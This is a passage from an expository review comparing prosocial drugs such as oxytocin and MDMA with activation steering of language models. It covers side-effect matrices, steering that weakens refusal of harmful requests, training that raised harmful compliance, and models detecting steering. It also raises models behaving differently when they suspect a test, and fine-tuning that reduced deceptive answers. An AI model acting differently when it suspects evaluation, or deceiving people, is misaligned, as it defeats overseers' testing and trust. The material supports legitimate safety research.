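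Cook and colleagues also built a steering vector from pairs of currency-trading prompts. One prompt in each pair described the model as a "rationally optimizing agent" and the other as a "fair and equitable agent". In the ordinary dictator game, this vector moved offers towards zero in one direction and towards half in the other. At extreme strengths it even made Gemma 3 share. The vector therefore captures more than the wording of one game, but it still moved offers between the same two answers, nothing and half.

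Sun and Zhang's steered model gave as much as $55 of its $100 on average, which doesn't fit a simple pull towards giving half. It also wrote about "making a difference" for the other player. This looks more like greater concern for the recipient, although a tendency to write larger numbers could also push the average above $50.

Better-chosen games could separate these explanations, because each predicts a different choice.

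| Test | More weight on the other player | Stronger aversion to inequality | A habit of answering "50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between (10, 30) and (14, 18) | Towards (10, 30) | Towards (14, 18) | No clear change |
| Divide $100 with someone who already has $100 | Larger gifts | Towards $0 | Towards $50 |
| Divide $100 when the recipient gets four times the gift | Towards $100 | Towards $20 | Towards $50 |

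Zhang and colleagues changed the multiplier, and steering still raised the gifts. But either giving more weight to others or a pull towards giving 50 could raise them, so the size of the gifts also matters for telling the two apart.

The choice between two fixed splits is the most useful of the three tests, because the model can answer with a letter instead of an amount. Researchers could give a model several hundred such choices, as Hu's team did with people, and swap the letters at random. They could then estimate w and λ with and without steering, adding a constant for any general push towards the generous option. If steering increases w, raising the other player's gain from, say, $12 to $24 should change the steered model's choices more than the unsteered model's. If steering increases only the constant, the model will choose the generous option more often, but its choices will be no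 more sensitive to the size of that gain. Hu and colleagues could add the same constant to their own analysis to check whether gamma stimulation made the partner's payoff count for more.

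## What else changes: group favouritism and side effects

A treatment that makes someone care more about one person may make them treat another worse. Oxytocin became the best-known example after several experiments suggested that it made men favour their own group, and Dubljević and Racine listed this favouritism as its main fault as a moral enhancer. The evidence is mixed, and is stronger for helping one's own group than for wanting to harm outsiders. Researchers can check for side effects much more thoroughly in language models than in people, and have found that steering one behaviour usually changes dozens of others.

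### Helping insiders or harming outsiders

Parochial altruism means making a personal sacrifice to help one's own group or to fight its rivals. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2015) call its two possible motives ingroup love and outgroup hate in *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology*. The psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues tried to separate these motives in three double-blind experiments, reported in *The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans* (2010). Men took oxytocin or a placebo and made decisions that affected their own earnings, their group's and a rival group's.

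In one game that separates the motives, each player can contribute to two pools. Both pools help the player's own group of three equally, but money in the second also takes money from the rival group. Suppose each euro in either pool pays 50 cents to every member of the player's group, and each euro in the second pool also takes 50 cents from every rival. A man who puts €1 into the first pool loses 50 cents overall and gives his two group-mates 50 cents each. He has no reason to prefer the second pool unless he wants the rivals to lose. *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* (Triki, Daughters and De Dreu, 2022) reports that oxytocin raised contributions to the first pool and did not change contributions to the second. If the men saw their rivals as enemies, a drug that strengthened the whole of Byrnes's "compassion / spite circuit" should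 have raised both.

Men who don't want to hurt outsiders may still do so in defence. In *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members*, De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues (2012) analysed the choices of 102 men, each of whom represented a group of three in a prisoner's dilemma against another group's representative. Mutual cooperation paid 7 and mutual defection paid 6. A man who defected against a cooperator got 8, and the cooperator got either 1 or 5. The researchers set the cooperator's payoff separately for him and for his two group-mates, so a betrayal could leave him, them, all three or none of them with only 1.

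Men who stood to lose a lot themselves defected often, with or without oxytocin. Men with little to lose defected more when their group-mates were vulnerable, but only if they had taken oxytocin. The drug did not change how often they expected the other side to defect. When their group-mates were vulnerable, men on oxytocin defected about 0.8 more times over five choices than they expected their opponents to, so they did more than match an expected attack.

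The design is ingenious, but it divided 102 men among eight combinations of spray and payoffs, or about 13 in each. The key result is an interaction between three factors, with a p-value of 0.016. Kosfeld's trust experiment had larger groups, with 29 men in each, and its main finding still failed to replicate.

Whether a man defects to protect his friends or out of spite also matters less to outsiders than to psychologists, because an opponent who cooperates loses the same amount either way. De Dreu and colleagues add that defection tends to provoke more defection, so men who defect defensively may bring about the attack they feared.

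### Attitudes and lies

The five experiments in *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011) measured favouritism outside economic games. Two used the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people link each group with good or bad words. Another measured how readily men attributed uniquely human emotions to each group. In the last two, men could save several people by sacrificing one, who belonged either to their own group or to another. Oxytocin increased favouritism towards the men's own group and, to a lesser extent, negative treatment of outsiders.

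Loyalty can also conflict with honesty. *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders* describes a trial in which 60 men predicted coin tosses and reported their own success, which let them lie to earn money for their group. Men on oxytocin lied more and faster. De Dreu, who co-led the trial, says in The Scientist's *Oxytocin Boosts Dishonesty* that the drug "shifts people's focus from themselves to their group or tribe". Like Sparrow's judge, the liars did wrong to help someone.

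Triki and colleagues explain such results with a "tend-and-defend" account, in which oxytocin leads animals and people to care for their group and protect it from threats. They describe willingness to join a conflict with four quantities, each between −1 and 1.

| Quantity | Meaning | Effect of oxytocin, according to Triki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| α_I | Concern for one's own group | Increases |
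| α_O | Concern for the rival group | Usually unchanged, sometimes increases |
| β | Perceived threat from the rivals | Stronger attention and response to threats |
| γ | Expected gain in reputation from taking part | Closer compliance with group norms |

A person is more likely to fight when α_I, β or γ is positive, or when α_O is negative. The account draws on animals as well as people, including wild meerkats that spent more than twice as long on guard after receiving oxytocin. The account as a whole is hard to test, because a researcher who finds more fighting after oxytocin can attribute it to any of three quantities. A clearer prediction is that oxytocin should promote defence much more than attack.

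### Later tests

Zhang, Gross and colleagues, including De Dreu, tested attack and defence separately in *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* (2019). (This is not the Zhang who studied altruism in Llama.) The team recruited 480 men for 80 contests, each between three attackers and three defenders. In every round, each man received 20 units and chose how many to spend on fighting. If the attackers spent more in total than the defenders, they took everything the defenders had left. Otherwise, all six men kept what they had not spent.

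Timing matters a great deal in this game. Suppose the defenders spend 15 units in total and each attacker spends 6 of their 20. The attackers win the defenders' remaining 45 units, so each finishes with 14 + 15 = 29. If the defenders spend 30 and each attacker spends 11, the attackers win again, but each finishes with 9 + 10 = 19, less than the 20 they would have kept by not attacking.

More attackers contributed nothing after oxytocin, but attacking groups won about as often on oxytocin (24.8% of rounds) as on placebo (26.6%) and wasted less money on failed attacks. When the men had to decide simultaneously, groups on oxytocin were also better at attacking after the defenders had spent little. This counts against the idea that oxytocin promotes only defence. However, both sides in each contest received the same spray, so changes in the defenders may have contributed.

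Cherki, Winter and colleagues tested women as well as men in *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* (2024). The 204 participants played 30 rounds in pairs against a rival pair. Each player received 2 units and could keep or invest them. If one pair had more investors than the other, both its members received 5 units, even if only one had invested. Investing therefore meant risking one's own money for a bonus that the partner would share.

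Oxytocin had no significant effect overall on how often players invested, whereas they should have invested more often if it simply made people do more for their group. Women invested less often on oxytocin than on placebo, while men invested equally often on both. On placebo, men whose testosterone rose more during the game were more likely to invest, especially when investing was likely to lose them money. Oxytocin seemed to remove this link. Women showed no clear link between testosterone and investing on either oxytocin or placebo.

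The result suggests that oxytocin may restrain costly rivalry in some men, but Cherki and colleagues did not preregister the study. The interaction between oxytocin, testosterone and sex had an odds ratio equivalent to about 5, but the sample could reliably detect only interactions above 6.7. The researchers also measured the change in testosterone from just before the game to just after it, so investing may have raised the men's testosterone, rather than the other way round.

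Researchers can also measure the oxytocin that people release naturally. In *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking*, Terris, Beavin and colleagues (2018) took blood from 399 people before and after a group activity, such as singing, marching or playing a drawing game. Participants then divided $10 with a member of their own group and with an outsider.

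| Average amount | Own group | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer, oxytocin rose | $5.24 | $5.26 |
| Ultimatum offer, oxytocin did not rise | $5.29 | $4.98 |
| Dictator gift, oxytocin rose | $4.34 | $3.88 |
| Dictator gift, oxytocin did not rise | $4.21 | $3.72 |

People whose oxytocin rose made equal offers to their own group and to outsiders in the ultimatum game, but in the dictator game they still favoured their own group about as much as everyone else did. Recipients can refuse an offer in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game, so these people may have had different expectations about what outsiders would accept without caring more about them. The researchers also did not choose whose oxytocin rose, so the rise may not have caused the difference.

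The claim about group favouritism has held up only in part. *Oxytocin promotes intuitive rather than deliberated cooperation with the in-group* (2017) reports that the increase in cooperation within groups replicated in 65 men. Terris and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which oxytocin increased trust within groups without reducing trust in outsiders, and a study in which it increased Jewish Israelis' empathy for the pain of Palestinians but not for that of other Jewish Israelis. They argue that favouritism appears mainly when experimenters make groups compete, and that without competition oxytocin is more likely to benefit both groups.

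On this evidence, oxytocin may increase loyalty in some competitive settings, but it has not been established to cause general hostility to outsiders. Much of the support comes from De Dreu and his collaborators, who mostly tested small numbers of men. Results from the larger studies are mixed. A preregistered trial as large as Declerck's, with men and women playing both competitive and non-competitive games, would be far more informative than another experiment with 60 men.

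### Sixty-seven behaviours at once

A drug trial can measure only a few outcomes before its participants tire or the drug wears off. In August 2026, Ong and colleagues reported how steering affected 67 behaviours in three small models: two versions of Gemma 3, with 4 billion and 12 billion weights, and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours cover seven areas, including coding, tutoring, emotional support and safety. The team built a steering vector for each behaviour, and in each model 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour.

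The team recorded the results in a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured behaviour. They filled in the cell for the effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B in four steps.

1. They steered the model with A's vector at five strengths, within the range where it still wrote normal text. At each strength they collected four answers to each of 96 prompts, which ranged from requests to fix code to borderline harmful questions.
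2. A separate judge model scored every answer for B on a scale from 1 to 4.
3. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores, to find how much B changed per unit of steering strength.
4. They averaged the 96 slopes and tested whether the average differed from zero, with a correction for the thousands of cells in the table.

Suppose the usable strengths run from −1 to 1, and B's average score rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.6 across that range. The slope is 0.3, and the total change is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points. Filling the matrix took about 128,000 answers per model.

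Steering one behaviour typically changed roughly 22 others significantly in the smaller Gemma model and 32 or 33 in the other two. A typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the usable range, and the largest exceeded a full point. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects did not come merely from disturbing the model. In the smaller Gemma, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only nine.

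Many of these effects belong to a single pattern, running from short answers to elaborate ones, that accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. A model that takes more initiative also explains more and is less concise, so a developer shouldn't count these as unrelated problems. But about half of the significant effects changed little after the researchers removed this pattern.

A second judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the first's, but two language models may make the same mistakes about what counts as, say, empathy. When people rated answers for 15 of the main behaviours without knowing how the model had been steered, their ratings matched the judge's ordering for only four. The matrix is therefore good evidence that steering changes many features of a model's answers, but weaker evidence of which changes people would notice.

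### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

Developers often check for side effects by comparing vectors. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If a generosity vector's similarity to the refusal vector is near 0, they expect it not to affect refusal.

Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour often affects a second differently from how steering the second affects the first. In the smaller Gemma, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer includes what is uncertain, while an answer focused on uncertainty leaves out other things. Among the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

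No measure of similarity can predict both effects in such a pair correctly, because A is exactly as similar to B as B is to A. Suppose steering A raises B by 0.3 points and steering B lowers A by 0.3. A method based on similarity has to make the same prediction for both effects, so it gets at least one wrong. Similarity did poorly on the other pairs too. Even the best version explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

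Similarity's failure to predict side effects matters most for safety. Ong and colleagues cite several studies in which steering a model towards complying with harmless requests, or towards a particular writing style, made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In their own data, vectors more similar to the refusal vector did not increase refusal more, so low similarity is no evidence that a vector is safe. They did not single out generosity, but a vector that makes a model more willing to please could plausibly weaken refusal, just as emotion vectors influence flattery. To find out, a developer would have to steer the model, give it harmful requests and count the refusals.

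### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues also developed a way to forecast side effects without steering the model at all. They first collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model. From these they trained a probe for each behaviour, which is a list of numbers that estimates from the activations how strongly an answer shows that behaviour. They also estimated how a change at the layer where they add the vector would alter the activations four to five layers later, where the probe reads them. The forecast is:

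forecast effect of A on B = (W·v_A) · r_B

Here v_A is the steering vector for A, W describes how the layers in between transform v_A, and r_B is the probe for B. Because the method uses a vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other, the result for A's effect on B can differ from the result for B's effect on A.

Suppose a model has two activations, and the layers in between pass them on unchanged. The steering vectors are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, and the probes are (1, −0.5) for A and (0.5, 1) for B. Steering A should change B by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5. Steering B should change A by 0 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The two steering vectors are at right angles, so a developer who relied on their cosine similarity would have expected neither effect.

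Ong and colleagues tested the method on behaviours whose side effects they had not used to build it. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting the size of an effect, which depended mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changes under any steering. Because at least one in five of these predicted directions was wrong, developers can use the predictions to decide what to test first, but not as a substitute for testing.

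### The price of stronger steering

Doctors look for a dose that is high enough to work and low enough to avoid serious harm. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for the equivalent for steering in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Raj steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards, in both directions in each model, which gave 56 cases.

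For each case, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy by more than a fixed amount on any of three tests of knowledge and common sense. To be cautious, Raj required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit. Raj then tested that strength on new questions to see whether the behaviour still changed and accuracy stayed within the limit.

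| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that also passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5% of the 24) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7% of the 55) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8% of the 56) |

With the strictest limit on accuracy loss, only nine of the 56 cases passed both stages. The behaviour changed as intended in 23 of the 24 cases that reached the second stage, so nearly all the failures at that stage came from the accuracy requirement. Some of these failures may be measurement error, because a test with about 1,500 questions can't measure a loss of one percentage point precisely. Allowing a loss of three points made many more cases usable, but allowing five added little.

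Abilities that Raj had not protected often got worse. With the three-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10 percentage points. This estimate is rough, since each model answered only 64 problems and the fall was clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and stronger steering made the decline larger.

The effects also changed when the models wrote full answers instead of choosing between two options. Steering still raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. But steering towards refusal did not increase refusals, and steering either towards or away from hallucination (making things up) slightly increased it. Raj's seven behaviours did not include generosity, so a developer would have to repeat the procedure with a generosity vector and protect the abilities the model's users need.

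### Kinder to whom?

Neither Ong and colleagues nor Raj compared how a steered model treats different recipients. Sun and Zhang and the team that steered Llama measured how much their models gave, but did not report whether steering increased gifts to some recipients more than others. A vector built from examples of kindness to a user might make a model kinder only to that user.

A researcher could test for group favouritism by telling a model that it belongs to the red team and asking it to divide $100 with a red player or a blue one, in prompts that are otherwise identical. Suppose the unsteered model gives $30 to red players and $28 to blue ones, and the steered model gives $50 and $33. Steering raised gifts to red players by $20 and to blue players by $5, so it added $15 of favouritism. A researcher who looked only at the average gift would see a rise from $29 to $41.50 and might call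 the steering vector a success.

A model sometimes has a duty to favour someone, such as a customer it negotiates for. Arbitrary teams are a good first test because they give the model no such duty. The researcher could then vary the recipient's nationality, religion or language, or tell the model that the recipient is another AI model. Random vectors would again serve as the placebo.

The two-pool game from the oxytocin experiments would test whether steering also makes a model more willing to harm outsiders. The model could keep its money, put it into a pool that helps its team, or put it into a pool that helps its team equally but also takes money from the other team. If steering moved money from the first pool to the second, the model would have become more willing to harm outsiders, even if its total contributions had not changed.

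A last test could adapt the coin-toss trial. The researcher could have the model sell a user's car to a stranger, after telling the model about a fault that would lower the price. If the steered model hid the fault more often than the unsteered one, steering would have made it favour the user more at the stranger's expense.

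## Do the changes last, and does the subject notice or resist them?

Nearly all of these experiments tested people or models while the drug, current or vector was still acting, so they could not show whether the subject's disposition had changed or only its temporary state. The drugs' direct effects usually fade within hours or days, and there is little evidence that anyone stays kinder afterwards. In language models, the effect of steering ends when the researcher removes the vector, whereas training causes lasting changes that can spread far beyond the behaviour the developer meant to alter.

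It also matters whether the subject notices the intervention. People who know they have taken MDMA may act the way they think MDMA users are supposed to act, and a model that detected steering might behave differently because of it.

### How long the drugs act

Researchers usually start testing within about an hour of an oxytocin spray because they expect its effects to fade over the next hour or two. About half of a citalopram dose is still in the blood after a day and a half, but Crockett's team measured the price people put on pain only while the drug was acting. Hu's team alternated real and sham stimulation in short blocks, which makes sense only if the effect of the current disappears quickly.

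MDMA's effects last for several hours. In trials of MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder, therapists stayed with patients for at least eight hours, according to *Midomafetamine Capsules*, a US Food and Drug Administration presentation (Farchione, 2024). Borissova and colleagues took some measures three days after the dose, which is still too soon to show a lasting change in disposition.

A drug could have a lasting influence through what a person learned while taking it, even after it has left the body. The neuroscientist Gül Dölen has studied this in mice. Young mice easily learn to prefer a place where they have had company, but adults mostly lose this ability. Dölen's team found that MDMA restored the ability in adults for about two weeks, but only if they had been with other mice while the drug was acting. If people respond the same way, MDMA makes them easier to influence for a while,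 and whether they become kinder depends on who influences them.

### An extremist in a study of touch

The best-known case of an apparently lasting change came from a study of whether MDMA makes being touched more pleasant, which Harriet de Wit's laboratory at the University of Chicago was running in February 2020. One volunteer wrote at the bottom of a questionnaire that the experience had helped him with a personal problem, and asked the researchers to look up his name. According to Nuwer's *How a dose of MDMA transformed a white supremacist*, they discovered that he had recently led a regional branch of a white nationalist group. They feared that he was planning violence, but he told them that love was the most important thing.

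*Can MDMA Change Sociopolitical Values?* (de Wit, Bershad and colleagues, 2021) describes the case. The man took 1.5 mg of MDMA per kilogram under double-blind conditions. The researchers had told him only that he might receive a stimulant, a sedative or a placebo, so he had no particular reason to expect his values to change. While the drug was acting, he decided that his priorities were wrong and that he had treated the people close to him badly. That evening he emailed the antifascist activists who had published his identity. He wanted them to take the information down, but he also felt he understood why they had exposed him. They went on to exchange hundreds of emails.

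The timing suggests that MDMA contributed. According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *MDMA against white supremacy*, which reprints parts of Nuwer's article, he still held his racist views when he arrived and regretted only the mistakes that had led to his exposure. But activists had exposed him only two months earlier. He had lost his job, everyone in his personal life had cut him off, and he was having panic attacks, so he had strong reasons to reconsider his views even without the drug. De Wit and colleagues rely on an interview from several months later and report no measure of his views or conduct before the dose.

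The change was also incomplete. Eight months later, he had not fully resolved his problems and found it hard to sustain the feelings he had had on MDMA, though therapy helped him maintain the changes. This is roughly what Byrnes's theory would predict, since the warmth faded, and new relationships and regular treatment supported the changes that remained. The case also resembles the drug-assisted moral learning that Earp proposed, except that it was unplanned.

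Other extremists have taken MDMA without changing their views. The reprinted extracts mention neo-Nazi groups whose members use MDMA and other psychedelics, and researchers who think such drugs amplify whatever is already in a person's mind. Nuwer concludes that MDMA does not remove prejudice on its own but might help someone who is already prepared to reconsider, though a single case can't show how often that happens.

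### Why people can tell they have taken MDMA

The man in Chicago did not know what he had been given, but most people in MDMA trials can guess whether they got the drug. MDMA raises the pulse and blood pressure and changes mood and perception for hours, and an inactive placebo does not. Researchers call this functional unblinding, because a trial designed to be double-blind isn't blind in practice.

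The best figures come from two PTSD trials, with 195 participants, that Lykos Therapeutics used to support its application to sell MDMA as a medicine. Participants had three sessions with either MDMA or a placebo, along with psychotherapy. In the second trial, researchers asked them which they thought they had received.

| What participants believed | Those on MDMA (52 answers) | Those on placebo (44 answers) |
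|---|---|---|
| MDMA | 49 (94%) | 9 (20%) |
| Could not tell | 2 (4%) | 2 (5%) |
| Placebo | 1 (2%) | 33 (75%) |

One way to score blinding is to take the share of people who guessed correctly which treatment they got and subtract the share who guessed wrong. Random guessing gives a score of about 0, and all correct guesses give 1. The score was 0.92 for people on MDMA and 0.55 for those on placebo. In Declerck's oxytocin trial, by contrast, men on placebo were slightly more likely than men on oxytocin to think they had taken a hormone.

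Unblinding could account for some of the benefit in the trials. On a scale of PTSD symptoms from 0 to 80, scores in the second trial fell by about 24 points with MDMA and 15 with placebo, a difference of 9. For example, if hope improved the MDMA group's average score by 3 points and disappointment worsened the placebo group's by 3, the drug itself would account for only 3 of the 9 points. Nobody knows the real figures, and Farchione and other FDA staff said there was no straightforward way to calculate them. The raters who scored symptoms by video interview did not know which treatment each patient had received, but that prevents bias only from the raters' expectations, not the patients'.

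A better placebo would produce feelings of its own. In 2016 the FDA suggested either a low dose of MDMA or niacin, a vitamin that can make the skin flush. The company preferred an inactive placebo, replying that niacin could worsen PTSD symptoms and that low doses of MDMA had made some participants more anxious.

In studies of prosociality, unblinding weakens positive results more than null ones. People who know they have taken a drug famous for making people loving may report more closeness just because they expect to feel it. The same expectation should have encouraged Borissova's volunteers to give more money, but they didn't.

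### The FDA's decision

In June 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show MDMA to be effective for PTSD, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks (Pharma Manufacturing, *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA PTSD drug*). The FDA rejected Lykos's application that August.

In its letter to the company, published a year later, the FDA (2025) gave another reason besides unblinding: trial staff had been trained not to record pleasant effects, such as euphoria, as adverse events. Such effects matter for judging whether people might abuse a drug.

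The agency's second objection was that nobody had shown the benefit lasted. The main results were from eight weeks after the final dose. A follow-up study assessed each participant only once, between six months and two years later, and obtained symptom scores from 137 of the original 195. People who had done well may have been more willing to return, and many had used other treatments in the meantime.

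The third objection was that about 40% of participants had used MDMA before, which made them more likely to recognise it and to expect it to help. Rick Doblin, founder of the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), which started the research, replied that previous users had not responded significantly differently from the others. This is weak reassurance, because people new to the drug recognised it too. If 40% of the 52 people on MDMA in the table had used it before, about 31 had not, and at least 28 of those 31 correctly guessed that they had taken it.

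Doblin also complained that the FDA had changed its advice. *FDA Releases Complete Response Letter on Declining MDMA-Assisted Therapy for PTSD* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) reports his claim that the agency had recommended a placebo instead of a low dose of MDMA, then asked the company in its letter to consider a low dose. But the FDA says that it suggested a low dose at the 2016 meeting and the company resisted. The agency accepted the placebo design in 2017 but repeated its concern about blinding.

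In its letter, the FDA recommended a new trial with few or no previous users, a measure of participants' expectations at the start, and blinded follow-up at least once a month. In July 2026 the FDA published final guidance on psychedelic trials. For long-lasting conditions such as PTSD, the agency advises measuring the benefit at 12 weeks in a double-blind trial and following patients for longer to detect relapses, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). In August, MAPS (2026) responded to a report that the company, now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals, had applied again without running a new trial. The new application starts a new review, but the old follow-up study can't answer the FDA's question about whether the benefit lasts.

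### Models that correct themselves

Once the researcher removes the steering vector, its effect can persist only through the text the model wrote while steered. That text remains part of the model's input as the conversation continues, so a generous first answer may influence the second. The influence ends in a new conversation, which doesn't include the earlier text.

Some models recover while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday and mathematical topics while steering them towards an unrelated concept. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining how to calculate a probability while the researchers strengthened a feature for human body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned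 to probability. Its second attempt was much better, though it still contained a stray reference to optics.

The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judge model scored each attempt and looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right". Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers. It restarted and improved on its first attempt in 3.8% of all steered answers, compared with less than 1% for each of the four smaller models. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials.

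To find features involved in the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues compared answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. They found 26 features whose activity differed. Ablating all 26 cut the share of answers with more than one attempt by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Ablating random features with similar activity did not reduce successful corrections. The 26 features therefore contribute to the restarts, but most restarts still occurred without them.

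Another experiment suggests that the model mostly reacts to its own text rather than to the steering itself. The researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the start of an off-topic answer and let it continue. The copy restarted 7 to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted 2 to 3% of the time. So a model can detect an error in its answer without detecting anything unusual in its activations.

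It is harder to explain why the model does better after a restart. McKenzie and colleagues kept steering the model and scored the relevance of what it wrote next. The score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after relevant text written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own corrections. Relevant context therefore explains about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might explain the rest, or some process inside the model might counteract the steering vector.

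We can infer little about generosity vectors from this result, because the concepts were unrelated to the questions. Describing body positions in a mathematics answer is an obvious mistake, but giving away $50 instead of $15 is not, so a model steered towards generosity may have nothing to correct. McKenzie and colleagues list steering towards honesty or harmful content among the cases that still need testing. They also found that a simple instruction to stop and get back on track raised the restart rate to 31.7%, which could help against an attacker but hinder a developer who was steering for safety.

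### Detecting a vector without resisting it

Earlier work at Anthropic found that Claude models could sometimes, but not reliably, report a concept that researchers had added to their activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested whether training could make this reliable. They fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts, adding a vector for a concept such as "London" and training the model to report it. Some examples had no vector or a random one, so the model would not learn to always report a concept.

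On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected the vector 95.5% of the time, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept 71.2% of the time. None of the models reported a vector when there was none. But in a test on Gemma 2 9B, the model detected vectors that pointed in much the same direction as those from training and missed almost all vectors that researchers had calculated in a very different way.

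Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked five of them factual questions while steering them towards a particular wrong answer. All five gave that answer more often after detection training than before. The increase ranged from 4 percentage points in the smaller Qwen model to 25 in Gemma, which gave the wrong answer 14% of the time before training and 40% afterwards.

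Part of the increase arose because untrained models under strong steering often wrote gibberish, which did not count as the wrong answer, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The researchers also suggest that detecting the steering changes what a model reports but not the computation that produces its other answers. Similarly, almost all the people who took MDMA in the PTSD trial knew they had taken it, and knowing did not stop the drug from acting, though the two cases may be alike only in this respect.

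Training also had harmful side effects that persisted without any steering. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of a set of harmful requests before it learned to detect vectors and 23% afterwards, although half of its training examples were ordinary instructions meant to preserve its abilities. Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 83% to 13%, but reducing the change to its weights by a tenth raised it to 33% without reducing detection.

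A model that can detect steering may behave differently than it would if unaware of it. Some safety tests steer a model to see how it behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested, but a model that recognised the vector might treat it as evidence of a test. This would be the counterpart of functional unblinding in drug trials, although models without special training seldom detect vectors well enough for this to be a serious problem yet.

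### Activations that drift back

A model can also undo a small change to its activations without detecting it. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations from ordinary text in various directions and measured whether the next layers pushed neighbouring points together or apart. Activations from ordinary text lay in regions where the layers moved neighbouring points closer together, with barriers between regions. Artificial activations gradually came to behave more like natural ones as they passed through the layers.

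The researchers call these regions basins because activations settle in them somewhat as water collects in a hollow. In a simplified example, a model has one activation and two basins, centred on 0 and 10, and each layer moves the activation halfway towards the nearer centre. If a researcher adds 4 to an activation of 0, the next three layers change it to 2, 1 and 0.5, which almost undoes the push. If the researcher adds 6 instead, the activation is now in the other basin, and the layers change it to 8, 9 and 9.5.

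Finlayson and colleagues found something like this for refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Activations from refusals fell into one basin and those from compliant answers into another. Moving an activation into the refusal basin at a single word or word fragment was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. They also steered a model from English to Chinese and got better results by adjusting the steering strength each time so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin.

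Nobody has looked for basins of generosity. If they exist, they might help explain why steering so often moved gifts between nothing and half, with few amounts in between. A steering strength that worked on one prompt also would not reliably work on another, because some activations would start closer to a barrier than others.

### Training a model to treat others like itself

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects last until somebody trains the model again. In 2024 Marc Carauleanu, Cameron Berg and colleagues at AE Studio, the company behind McKenzie's study, used a method they called self-other overlap fine-tuning to make a model represent others more as it represents itself. The team reasoned that the model would then deceive others less. The idea came from research on empathy, which found that some of the same brain regions respond when people feel pain and when they see someone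 else in pain. In one study, this overlap was greater in people who had donated a kidney to a stranger.

The method uses pairs of prompts that are nearly identical, except that one is about the model and the other is about somebody else. The researchers run both prompts, compare the activations at a chosen layer, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference, which is the average of the squared gaps between matching activations. For example, if a model with two activations produces (1, 4) for the prompt about itself and (3, 0) for the other prompt, the gaps are 2 and 4, and the difference is (4 + 16) ÷ 2 = 10. If training brings the activations to (2, 3) and (3, 2), the difference falls to 1.

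To test for deception, the team told each model that it had a cheap object in one room and an expensive one in another. Bob wanted to steal something and asked where the expensive object was. The model could protect the object only by lying.

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% |

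General ability did not fall in the smallest model and fell only slightly in the other two. The effects are large, but they do not show that the models came to care about Bob. The training prompts resembled the test, and a model that confused Bob's question with its own might tell the truth without any concern for honesty, by naming the room it would choose for itself.

The test is also an odd measure of prosociality, since most people would think it reasonable to lie to a burglar, and a model that cared about the object's owner might well do so. The results are evidence about deception. A developer would have to test separately whether the training makes a model more generous or more helpful to people in need.

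A deeper objection is that useful help depends on telling oneself and others apart. A doctor has to know that the pain is the patient's and the patient may want something the doctor wouldn't. The team wants to increase overlap only as far as it can without hurting a model's performance. But if a model performs better when it keeps the distinction, later training might restore it, and the deception could come back too.

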